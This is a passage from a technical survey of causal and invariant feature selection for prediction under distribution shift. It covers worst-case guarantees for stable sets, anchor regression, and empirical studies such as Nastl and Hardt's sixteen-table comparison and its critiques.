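Whether the second stage helps depends on the margin Δ, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the next best. Let N be the number of candidates that survive the first stage. If the source data are unlimited and the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor, the procedure matches it once Δ exceeds a constant times

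log N / n

Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases may require a margin of order √(log N / n), much larger than the log N / n that averaging candidates can achieve. With 512 candidates and a margin of 0.1, and ignoring constants, choosing one candidate takes about 620 labels and averaging takes about 60. Averaging helps because the squared error of the average of two predictors is lower than the average of their squared errors by a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions. If two candidates look equally good but disagree, combining them is therefore safer than guessing which is better.

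The guarantee also requires at least on the order of p·log p target labels, no matter how large the margin is. It therefore does not apply when there are many features and very few labels.

The required margin also grows with the number of candidate sets, N. If all 2^p subsets of the p features remain after the first stage, log N is about 0.69p, and the required margin is of the same order as the error of learning from the target alone. With 20 features, log N would be about 14, but only about 2 if a test of invariance had reduced the list to eight sets. The theorem does not require the candidates to be causal or invariant. Invariance is useful here because it can shorten the list without losing a good predictor.

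Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better when there are two candidates. For example, the target could be either of two environments, each with two equally common kinds of patient. In the first, the average label is √Δ for one kind and 0 for the other, and in the second these averages are swapped. One candidate is exactly right in the first environment and the other in the second, and using the wrong one adds Δ to the error. The source data are the same in both cases, so only target labels can help choose between the candidates. When the noise has variance 1, detecting a difference of √Δ in an average takes on the order of 1/Δ observations. With fewer than about 0.1/Δ labels, any method has at least a 3/8 chance of an extra error of Δ/8 or more in one of the two environments.

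This matches the procedure's guarantee for two candidates. For longer lists, Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the log N factor is necessary. When the margin between candidates is too small to detect, choosing the wrong one also causes only a small loss.

Large shifts make the choice easier. In their version of the skin cancer example, two causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, and a second symptom keeps its mechanism. The target errors are:

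| Features used | Target error |
|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| First cause only | 2 + t² |

Using all four features is best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, the stable set wins by a margin that grows with t², so fewer labels are enough to identify it. If the source environments differ only in the first cause, ICP reports that cause alone, which is correct but gives the worst predictor in the table. Eight sets pass the test, however, and the best stable set is among them. In simulations with eight target labels, the procedure's error approached 1/2 for large shifts. With four labels and moderate shifts, it could not reliably discard the bad candidates and did worse than the stable set. (Such small samples fall outside the theorem.)

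Kostin and colleagues then tested their procedure on three real datasets. The first came from a light tunnel, a device like the one Kühne and colleagues used. The candidates were the feature sets that passed ICP's test in three source environments, and the target was an intervention that caused a strong shift. The regression on pooled source data had the largest error, and ICP's output also did worse than the new procedure. The new procedure had a low error with few target labels, and with more labels it beat simply choosing the best-scoring candidate. The comparison with ICP is somewhat unfair, because ICP did not use the target labels.

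The second dataset measured the activity of ten genes, one of which was the label. ICP's test rejected every subset of the other nine, probably because of hidden variables and nonlinear relations, so the team used all 512 subsets as candidates. Any gain on these data would support using target labels, but not invariance.

The third experiment was to predict the brightness of the tunnel's lamp from photographs, using features from CLIP, a pretrained image network. The 21 candidates came from ordinary training, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and a method that minimizes the error in the worst environment, each applied to every combination of the three source environments. When trained on all three environments, the methods produced very similar predictors, and all did badly on the target. Only the new procedure did about as well as whichever was better, the best candidate or a model trained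 on the target labels alone. Choosing the best-scoring candidate sometimes did worse than ignoring the source data. The experiment used only five runs. In all three experiments, the team set the procedure's two constants by a rule of thumb that the theorem does not cover.

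## What a stable set guarantees on a new distribution

Without labels from the new environment, we cannot measure how well a predictor works there. A stable set of features still comes with a guarantee about the worst case, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved. Let S be a set of features, and let f_S(x) be the average label among cases with X_S = x. The theorem has these premises:

- The distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every training environment.
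- It is the same in the new environment too.
- Apart from that, the new environment can be anything. The features outside S may depend on the label and on S in any way, or not at all.
- We know f_S at every value of X_S that can occur. (In the linear version, f_S is a straight-line function, so data from any range determine it.)
- The variables have a joint density and finite variance, and we measure error by the mean squared error.

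Under these premises, no continuous predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f_S, even if it uses every feature.

Although the theorem is not stated in terms of causes, the label's parents (its direct causes) satisfy the first two premises if no environment changes the label's mechanism and no hidden variable interferes. This gives the causal version, in which predicting from the label's parents is the best defence against arbitrary interventions on the features.

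### Why the theorem holds

Imagine an adversary who sees our predictor f and then picks the new environment. Start from any allowed environment Q, with density q, and write X_R for the features outside S. The adversary builds a second environment P with density

p(x_S, x_R, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_R)

P keeps the relation between X_S and the label but makes the remaining features pure noise. The proof then takes four steps:

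1. P is an allowed environment, because Y given X_S has the same distribution as before.
2. The error of f_S is the same in P as in Q, because it depends only on X_S and Y.
3. In P, hold X_R at any fixed value. The predictor f is then a function of X_S alone, and no function of X_S has a smaller mean squared error than the average label given X_S, which is f_S. Averaging over the values of X_R, f does no better than f_S in P.
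4. So for every environment Q, the adversary has an environment P where f does at least as badly as f_S does in Q. The worst case of f therefore cannot be better than the worst case of f_S.

In the cause-and-symptom model, the adversary could shuffle the temperature charts among the patients in ward A. Temperature (X2) would keep its variance of 3 but carry no information about severity. The predictor (X1 + X2)/2 would then have an error of ¼ + 1 + ¾ = 2, while predicting from the dose (X1) alone would still give an error of 1.

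The error of f_S at any given value of X_S is the variance of the label at that value, which is the same in every environment. In this model the variance is 1 at every dose, so the total error is 1 on every ward. If the variance depended on the dose and had no upper limit, every predictor could have an infinite worst-case error, and the theorem would be trivially true.

The theorem holds for any stable set, so it does not determine which one to use. If wards differ only in b, the effect of severity on temperature, both the empty set and the dose are stable. Predicting the average severity for everyone is worst-case optimal over environments that share the distribution of severity, while predicting from the dose is worst-case optimal over those that share the distribution of severity given dose. Choosing between them requires deciding which collection of environments is more realistic. Kühne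 and colleagues instead consider only the environments that interventions in a given causal model can produce, and give conditions under which the stable blanket is the best of all predictors in the worst case.

### The causal version with hidden variables

A hidden common cause can leave no stable set at all, as in the example of drug dose and fatigue. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, show that a worst-case guarantee can survive. Suppose Y = f(X) + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and may depend on X through hidden variables. Interventions on the features change neither f nor the distribution of ξ. For any other predictor g,

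E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))]

The causal function f has an error of E[ξ²] in every environment. If at least one allowed intervention makes X independent of the hidden variables, the last term is zero under that intervention, and g has an error of at least E[ξ²]. So f is worst-case optimal. In the fatigue example, a trial that assigns doses at random is such an intervention. A predictor that uses the drug's true effect has an error of 2 in every environment, and no predictor can have a lower error in the trial.

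Unlimited interventions are therefore sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Likewise, in the cause-and-symptom model, one possible ward with b = 0 is enough to make X1 worst-case optimal, because in that ward temperature carries no information and no predictor can have an error below 1.

### Searching for the most accurate stable set

When nobody knows a stable set in advance, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues search for one as follows:

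1. For each subset of the features, fit a linear regression to part of the data from all training environments together.
2. On the remaining data, test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. For normal data, it is enough to compare their variances. Otherwise, one can test whether the residuals are independent of the environment label.
3. Keep every subset whose p-value exceeds a threshold δ, such as 0.05.
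4. Of these, choose the subset with the smallest error on the held-out data. If none passes, choose the one with the largest p-value.

The threshold δ controls how strict the search is. At δ = 0 every subset passes, and the search normally uses all the features, as ordinary regression on the pooled data does. If the training environments are identical, the search keeps every feature that improves prediction, whereas invariant causal prediction selects none.

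In simulations with six features, three of which were causes, the search predicted about as well as a regression on the true causes once it had more than five training environments. For larger problems, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer a greedy version, which adds or removes one feature at a time. With 30 features it took 1.2 seconds on average, but it isn't guaranteed to find a stable set.

The worst-case theorem applies to the chosen set only if that set is also stable in the new environment. The same authors mention a more cautious option, which is to report the predictions of all the passing sets. Suppose the training wards all have b = 1, so that X1 alone and X1 with X2 both pass. For a patient with X1 = 2 and X2 = 0, the predicted severity is 2 using X1 alone and 1 using both features. Reporting both predictions shows the doctor that the prediction depends on how the new ward treats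 fever.

### The worst case is not the typical case

A predictor can have the best worst case and still lose in most environments. With v = 1, the error of (X1 + X2)/2 on a ward with effect b is

(1 − b)²/4 + (1 − b/2)² + ¼ = 1.5 − 1.5·b + b²/2

Predicting from X1 alone always has an error of 1. The two predictors have equal error when b² − 3b + 1 = 0, which gives b = (3 ± √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. Between these values, the predictor that includes the symptom has the lower error.

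| b in the new environment | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Error of X1 alone | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The effect of severity on temperature can fall by half and the unstable predictor still wins. It also wins if the effect doubles.

Suppose b varies between new wards with mean 1 and variance τ². The average error of (X1 + X2)/2 is then 0.5 + τ²/2, so X1 alone is better on average only if τ² exceeds 1. At τ² = 1 the averages are equal, but if b is normally distributed, the unstable predictor is still better on about 68% of wards and worse by a larger average margin on the rest.

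Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for the average case. In their model, environments differ only in the effect of the label on one feature, and these effects are drawn at random from one distribution. If the effects average zero, ordinary regression on the pooled data does worse on average in new environments than regression on the causes. If their average is not zero, this holds only when the effects vary enough. Consistent with this, their method did no better than pooling on a dataset about schools, which they suspected was because the schools differed too little.

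### Outside the range of the training data

The guarantee assumes that we know f_S everywhere, but the training data may cover only some feature values. Suppose all the training wards have doses between 0 and 2, and severity there equals the dose plus noise. At higher doses, severity might continue to rise, or it might level off at 2. If it levels off, extending the line to a dose of 5 predicts a severity of 5 when the true average is 2, which adds 9 to the expected squared error at that dose. No test on the training data would have revealed this error, even though the mechanism is the same on every ward.

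Christiansen and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. Suppose the causal function could be any continuous function and new interventions can push the features outside the training range. Then for any predictor and any number c, some model fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case error at least c higher than the best achievable. This holds even if the training data determine the causal function exactly within their range.

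Prediction outside the range of the data is possible if the function's values inside that range determine it everywhere. Linear functions have this property, and so do smooth curves that continue as straight lines beyond the data. NILE, a method by Christiansen and colleagues, assumes the second kind of function. The data cannot confirm either assumption outside the range, so the analyst has to justify it from knowledge of the subject.

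A weaker assumption is that the function's slope never exceeds some K. Take two such functions that agree on the training range. At a distance δ outside it, each has moved at most δK from its value at the edge, so they differ by at most 2δK. If every intervention makes the features independent of the hidden variables, the extra squared error is therefore at most

4·δ²·K²

With K = 1, a dose of 2.1 adds at most 0.04, but a dose of 5 could add as much as 36. So this assumption helps only near the range of the training data.

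### Anchor regression: protection up to a chosen size

If unlimited shifts seem too pessimistic, one can choose a limit. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, do this for linear models. Their method needs a variable A, the anchor, that none of the other variables affects. It could be the environment label. Let r be the prediction error Y − w·X, and let r_A be its average given A. Anchor regression chooses the weights w that minimize

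E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²]

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary mean squared error. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments.

One of their examples has the same form as the model of drug dose and fatigue. Half the patients attend a hospital where A = 1 and half one where A = −1. The unrecorded severity H affects both the dose X and the fatigue Y:

X = A + H + M

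Y = X + 2H + N

H, M and N are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. At a new hospital, a constant t replaces A in the first equation. The error of predicting w·X there is

(1 − w)²·t² + (1 − w)² + (3 − w)² + 1

The anchor objective for the training data is the same expression with γ in place of t². Minimizing it therefore minimizes the worst error over all shifts with t² ≤ γ. The solution is w = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), which gives these errors:

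| Method | Slope w | No shift (t = 0) | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Anchor regression with γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| True causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Of the three, ordinary regression is best for shifts up to about 1.5, anchor regression for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal effect for larger shifts.

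Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with many features. The objective equals the worst error over shifts in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training, where γ sets the maximum size of the shifts. If the anchor acts directly on the label or on hidden variables, the guarantee covers shifts in those too.

The causal effect, by contrast, protects only against shifts in the features. If the average of the unrecorded severity H moved by t at the new hospital, the error of a model with slope w would grow by (3 − w)²·t². The increase would be 4t² for the causal slope of 1, but only about 1.8t² for ordinary regression. No slope protects against every shift in both H and dose, because the first requires a slope of 3 and the second a slope of 1.

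Anchor regression has a limitation too, because it adjusts only for differences in averages between environments. In environments A and B of the cause-and-symptom model, every variable has mean zero, so r_A is zero for any weights. Anchor regression therefore gives the same predictor as pooled regression for every positive γ, and that predictor had an error of 2.73 when b became −1.

A stable set also gives no protection against shifts in directions that the training environments did not explore. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies a linear model in which the new environment shifts the features in such directions. The training data then leave part of the causal effect undetermined, and the worst-case error of every method grows with the size of the new shift. When all the shifts are in new directions,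 the error of anchor regression grows as fast as that of ordinary regression. If the new shifts are large, the best strategy is to give no weight to the directions in which they occur. In the paper's tests on gene activity, anchor regression was among the best methods when the test data contained only familiar shifts, but it fell behind as the share of new ones grew.

### Penalizing features that look unstable

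The paper in which Gu and colleagues prove that finding stable sets is NP-hard also proposes a compromise, called invariance-guided regularization. First scale the features to have variance 1 in the pooled data. Then choose weights β to minimize

½·(average squared error over the training environments) + γ·Σ_j s_j·|β_j|

Here s_j measures how unstable feature j looks. In the simplest version, it is the typical difference between the best prediction from feature j alone in one environment and the best one for all environments together. A feature whose slope never changes has s_j = 0 and receives no penalty.

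Between environments A and B, only the slope on X2 changes, so the method penalizes only X2. As γ grows, the solution moves in a straight line from the pooled predictor to X1 alone. With v = 1 in the new environment, the errors along the way are:

| Predictor | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 0.74·X1 + 0.43·X2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 2.73 |
| Halfway: 0.87·X1 + 0.22·X2 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.65 |
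| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The halfway predictor keeps most of the gain at b = 1 and avoids most of the loss at b = −1. It predicts better than X1 alone when b is between about 0.13 and 5.07.

Gu and colleagues prove that this method gives the best worst-case performance, relative to predicting zero for everyone, when the covariance of each feature j with the label may differ from its pooled value by up to γ·s_j and the relations among the features stay fixed. The method therefore allows for larger changes in features that already changed during training.

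To allow for correlated causes, the full method examines every set of at most k features that contains feature j, and bases s_j on the most stable of these sets. A larger k handles more cases but takes longer. If each feature in the true stable set belongs to some stable set of at most k features, and no spurious feature does, then a large enough γ recovers the causal solution.

A spurious feature can still avoid the penalty if its slope happens to match across environments, as temperature's did in the earlier pair of wards. On those wards, the method reduces to pooled regression.

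### How large will the next shift be?

Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, so a predictor built to withstand any intervention gives up accuracy to guard against shifts that will rarely occur. Gu and colleagues illustrate this loss of accuracy with an example about cows and camels. In one training environment, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, and in another 70% do. A stable predictor ignores the background, which is the right choice where every cow stands on sand but discards useful information wherever more than half the animals stand on their usual background.

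But nobody knows the limit on future shifts. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the real interventions stay within an assumed set, the predictor with the best worst case over that set does at least as well in the worst case as the causal function, but it can do worse if they fall outside the set. For example, if we assume that b will stay between 0.5 and 1, the best worst-case predictor is 0.8·X1 + 0.4·X2, whose error never exceeds 0.8 in that range. At b = −1, its error is 2.48.

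Choosing γ does not avoid this problem. Gu and colleagues set it by testing on a separate validation environment, which is sensible if the next environment differs from the training data in a similar way to the validation environment. But validating on a ward with b = 0.5 would favour keeping temperature in the model, and it cannot show how likely a ward with b = −1 is.

The objection seems right about many everyday shifts, but it is weaker when a feature could plausibly lose all its predictive value. A broken thermometer would cause that, and it is hardly an unlimited intervention. One can also calculate the risk if the next ward will have either b = 1 or b = −1. If the probability of −1 is p, the expected error of (X1 + X2)/2 is 0.5 + 3p, so including temperature lowers the expected error only if p is below one in six. We cannot estimate p from the training wards, so it has to come from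 knowledge of how hospitals treat fever, or from a few labelled cases on the new ward.

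## Evidence on real data: do selected features hold up better?

Nastl and Hardt used 16 real datasets to test how often shifts are large enough for restricting the features to help. Predictors restricted to likely causes did not do better in a new environment than predictors that used every feature in any of the datasets. The result started a dispute, mostly about whether such datasets contain the kind of shift that feature selection guards against.

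### Sixteen tables, sorted by experts

The 16 tasks are all classifications from tabular data, such as whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or voted. Environments are groups such as US regions, hospitals or levels of education, and the team kept at least one of them out of training. They did not search the data for stable features. Instead they sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

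- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects it.
- An arguably causal feature is either causal in this sense or plausibly affects the label, even if the label may also affect it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

For the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the sorting was roughly as follows:

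| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal | Sex, education, marital status, having smoked in the past |
| Arguably causal, in addition | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health, use of health care |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity is not in the causal group because insulin therapy can lead to weight gain, so obesity may be both a cause and an effect of diabetes. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

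The strict rule avoids effects of the label, but it also removes many real causes. For income, it counts only age, sex, race and place of birth as causal, and classes education, occupation and hours worked as arguably causal. The worst-case theorem for causal predictors requires all the parents of the label, so the arguably causal set tests it more fairly, though that set still lacks any causes the dataset doesn't record.

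The team trained about 42,000 models for the main results, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned each method using only data from the training environments. The main results were:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which features gave the best accuracy in the new environment? | All features, in 16 of 16 tasks, up to error bars |
| Did the causal features do more than predict the majority class? | Essentially not, in 7 of 16 tasks |
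| Was the drop in accuracy smaller with all features than with causal ones? | Significantly so in 7 of 16 tasks |
| Did the drop differ between all features and arguably causal ones? | Not measurably, in 15 of 16 tasks |
| Did adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones help in the new environment? | Yes, in 5 of 5 tasks |
| Did invariant risk minimization (IRM) or similar methods beat standard models with arguably causal features? | No, in 8 of 8 tasks |

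"Up to error bars" means that using all the features was never significantly worse, though not necessarily significantly better every time. In the diabetes task, every plotted model, including one that always gives the same answer, was right for about 87% to 88% of people in the training environments and about 83% in the new one, so the choice of features made little difference to accuracy. The income task is more informative because accuracies in the new environment ranged from about 60% to 80%. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight.

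The size of the drop means little by itself. If a model always predicts the majority class, its accuracy changes only because that class is more common in one environment than another. In one task, predicting deaths in hospital, models trained on the causal features had a smaller drop than models trained on all the features, but only because the causal-feature models predicted that every patient would survive.

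The most surprising result is that adding the anti-causal features to the others improved the predictor. Used alone, they did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. They may have helped because their relation to the label didn't change. In the unemployment task, the anti-causal features include the number of weeks worked in the past year, and the new environment consists of people without a high school diploma. Losing a job reduces the weeks worked whatever a person's education, so this feature may remain a reliable effect of the label, like the blood marker in the ward model.

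Causal discovery algorithms did not do better than the experts. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) found any parents in only 1 of 6 tasks, the PC algorithm in 4 of 14, and FCI in 1 of 14. For unemployment, PC classified occupation and weeks worked as parents, but weeks worked is more plausibly an effect. Whenever an algorithm did find parents, the arguably causal features predicted better than those parents.

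Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether a few misclassified features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Removing a causal feature improved accuracy in the new environment in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. The feature was the skill being tested, such as rounding, which certainly affects the answer, so including a true cause hurt the predictor. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this. The environments are schools, so perhaps some schools teach a given skill earlier or better than others, which would change how hard the same question is for their students.

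### Why did using everything work?

Nastl and Hardt think the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs, but they don't think they have refuted the theory. They mention, for example, that some of the target's causal parents may be missing from the data. In their simulations, causal features had the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift. This agrees with the earlier break-even calculation, in which temperature remained worth using even if its relation to severity weakened by half.

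They also suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose environments differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, which is the covariate shift discussed earlier. The best prediction for each combination is the same in every environment, and a flexible model with enough data will come close to it, so dropping features can only lose information. This explanation does not cover label shift, in which the best prediction for the same feature values can change.

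Machlanski and colleagues object that the study never checked stability before calling a feature causal. They found that several of the supposedly causal features were among the most unstable. Many of the non-causal features hardly shifted, they add, so a model with access to the non-causal features had reliable information that the causal model lacked. On this view, the outcome is unsurprising because the experiment compared an unstable set with a larger one that contained many stable features.

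They illustrate the argument with a simulation in which

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. The sign s is +1 in training and either +1 or −1 in the test. With a single r, b = 1, and x, r and the noise independent with variance 1, the errors would be:

| Features used | s = +1 in the test | s = −1 in the test |
|---|---|---|
| x and r | 1 | 5 |
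| x alone | 2 | 2 |

This shows that a reversal can make the causal predictor better, but the simulation is an odd model of a non-causal feature. In the equation, r directly produces y, so changing s changes the label's mechanism. An effect of the label, like temperature in the ward model, would have suited the argument better.

The objection seems right as a defence of the theory, which never guaranteed anything for a feature set that is unstable or lacks some of the parents. But it does not justify the practical advice to find the causes and train on them, because experts following that advice would sort features much as Nastl and Hardt did. Machlanski and colleagues also did not run the experiment their argument requires, which is to select features from these tables by measured stability and then test the resulting predictor in the new environment.

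### Hidden variables and useful proxies

In *When Shift Happens* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that hidden variables affect both the features and the label, and that the distribution of these variables differs between environments. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label can then help predict the label by acting as a proxy for the hidden variables.

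A variant of an earlier example makes this concrete. Let Y = X1 + W + N, where W is an unrecorded risk factor, say smoking, that averages 0 at one hospital and 2 at another. W and N have variance 1 and are independent of X1. Suppose the records do include nicotine stains on the fingers, Q = W + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. The best predictor at the first hospital is X1 + 0.8·Q. The errors are:

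| Predictor | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 6 |
| X1 + 0.8·Q | 1.2 | 1.36 |

Including stains makes the predictor more accurate and much more stable, even though stains do not cause the illness and an expert asked for causes would leave them out. The set {X1, Q} is still not exactly invariant, because Q measures smoking imperfectly.

Reddy and colleagues go further and recommend learning relations that are specific to each environment. In one of their simulations, the label rises with a feature within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. IRM also got the direction wrong. An ordinary regression recovered the correct direction when given summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles. Using this method in a new hospital would require a batch of unlabelled records from that hospital, which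 an invariant predictor does not need.

They also reran part of Nastl and Hardt's comparison, using the same sorting by experts. Average accuracy in the new environments was:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
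| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalizes unequal errors across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These are averages over a few random settings of each method, so they understate what careful tuning could achieve. With XGBoost, the arguably causal features account for nearly all the gain over the causal features. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all the features. So the finding that all features are best holds for the best models one can train, but not for every method. The gap between arguably causal and all features is also small, so someone who prefers causes for another reason, such as interpretability, would usually lose little.

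To find out why more features help, Reddy and colleagues use a score called sign consistency. It is the fraction of moves from a smaller feature set to a larger one in which accuracy and some other quantity change together in the direction their theory predicts. For the dependence between the label and the environment given the features, which would be zero for an invariant set, the score was between 0.89 and 0.94, so accuracy tended to rise when this dependence fell. Taken at face value, this supports the aim of invariance but undermines the usual way of pursuing it, because the more stable sets were often the larger ones.

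The measurements behind this score look unreliable, however. For seven of eight datasets, the paper gives the dependence with all the features as between about 1.9 and 2.1. This is a conditional mutual information, and for a yes-or-no label it cannot exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. An exact identity connects it to three other quantities that the paper reports:

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

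With those three estimates, the dependence would be about 0.02 for unemployment, 0.10 for income and 0.42 for public health insurance. If these figures are closer to the truth, the label's relation to the features is fairly stable in some of the tables and clearly unstable in others.

Instability also does not show that hidden variables are its cause. The paper notes that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. These differences change the mechanism that generates the label, so they would make the relation unstable even if the data included every relevant fact about each household.

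### When an algorithm does the selecting

Experts chose the features in all these comparisons. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, let an algorithm choose, and it tests for stability as it goes. A set covering machine predicts "yes" only if a case satisfies every rule in a short list, such as "income below a certain amount" and "household above a certain size". The ordinary algorithm repeatedly adds the rule that excludes the most negative cases while losing few positive ones. The invariant version adds two checks:

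1. Before adding a rule, it looks at the cases that the rule would newly exclude. If the share of positives among them differs between environments, it rejects the rule.
2. After adding a rule, it looks at the cases that satisfy every rule so far. If the share of positives among them no longer differs between environments, it stops.

The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of candidate rules, whereas the running time of a full search doubles with each extra feature. However, the algorithm also has to assume that, apart from noise, the label comes from such a list of rules. In simulations that met this assumption, with two parents and one effect of the label, the algorithm relied on exactly the two parents in at least 96% of runs when there were one to seven irrelevant features, and in 86% to 96% when there were 10 to 200. ICP did about equally well with up to five irrelevant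 features, but its success rate fell to 9% with six and to zero with seven.

Godon and colleagues then used six of Nastl and Hardt's tables and treated the original training and test environments as two environments. With lists of ten rules, the invariant version used more causal features than the ordinary version on four tables and about as many on a fifth. The invariant version's test error was the same as the ordinary version's on one table and three to eight percentage points higher on the other five.

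This measures the downside of the stability checks but not their benefit, because each test set was a random half of the data and so contained the same two environments as the training half. The downside may also be larger than necessary. Some of these tables have more than a million rows, and at that size a test at the 5% level detects differences that hardly matter. For example, if 100,000 cases were split evenly between two environments, with 50% positives in one and 51% in the other, the test would detect the difference almost 90% of the time, and the algorithm would reject a rule because of it.

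Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, treat stability as a preference instead of a requirement. They give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and score a set of weights by

average loss over the environments + λ·(variance of the loss between environments)

where a lower score is better. A diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images, learns what plausible feature sets look like from a pool of candidates. The pool favours features that look stable by ICP's standard. The method then samples many good sets and keeps the k features that appear most often.

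On all 12 public tables, the selected features predicted better than those from seven other selection methods, and ICP came second. Most gains were modest. On German credit data, for example, the F1 score was 0.725, compared with 0.712 for ICP. The gain was much larger on two datasets, one of which had scores of 0.985 and 0.848. Removing the hints from ICP made performance vary more between test environments on all four datasets tested, though on one of them it also lowered the average error.

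These results do not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because every method had to choose the same number of features and none were compared with a model that used all the features. The team also created the environments artificially, by splitting the data on chosen attributes or transforming groups of features. This changes the distribution of the features but does not necessarily reverse any feature's correlation with the label.

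A weakness of the score is that the method trains a separate predictor in each environment, so what a feature indicates can reverse between environments without affecting the score. In an example with two wards, both with v = 1, severity raises temperature in one (b = 1) and lowers it in the other (b = −1). The best predictor from dose and temperature has an error of 0.5 on each ward, so the average is 0.5 and the variance is zero. For dose alone, the average is 1 and the variance is also zero. Keeping temperature therefore gives the better score, even though a single predictor for both wards should not use it.

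### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

If selection guards against reversals, its benefit should appear in data where a correlation reverses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes such a test, with spurious correlations planted in clinical data and flipped in the test environment. When the planted correlation was extreme, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the flip. Methods designed for new environments did significantly better only in these extreme cases, and they still did far worse than a model trained on the data without the planted correlation. Coloured MNIST, where IRM had its early success, also has a planted reversal.

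Results on ordinary image benchmarks look more like those on the 16 tables. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the task is to classify the objects in one style after training on the other three. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM. IRM did no better than ordinary training on any of the four styles.

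Nastl and Hardt point to more promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) on two other image tasks, classifying wild animals (Terra Incognita) and telling urban from non-urban scenes (Spurious PACS). But they list the method among those that assume some knowledge of the causal graph, so the results are weak evidence for what one can do without a graph. The method also learns a representation instead of selecting existing features.

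Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks cannot reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. They base this on the finding that models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If a benchmark penalized reliance on spurious features, some models would gain accuracy in the training environments by using them and lose accuracy in the new one.

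The ward model shows both patterns. Consider predictors of the form (1 − w)·X1 + w·X2, which put a weight w on the symptom, and let v = 1:

| Weight on the symptom | Error at home (b = 1) | Error after a mild shift (b = 0.75) | Error after a reversal (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 3.5 |

After the mild shift, the three predictors rank the same as in the training environment, so a benchmark with this shift would favour relying on the symptom. After the reversal, their ranking is reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, gives the corresponding condition: a dataset is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently noisy in the new environment.

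*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports accuracy on the line in many image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections. It also reports that spurious correlations are a concern in a text dataset of two million online comments. Its example of a shift that matters is a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images in the model's training data showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who need it most.

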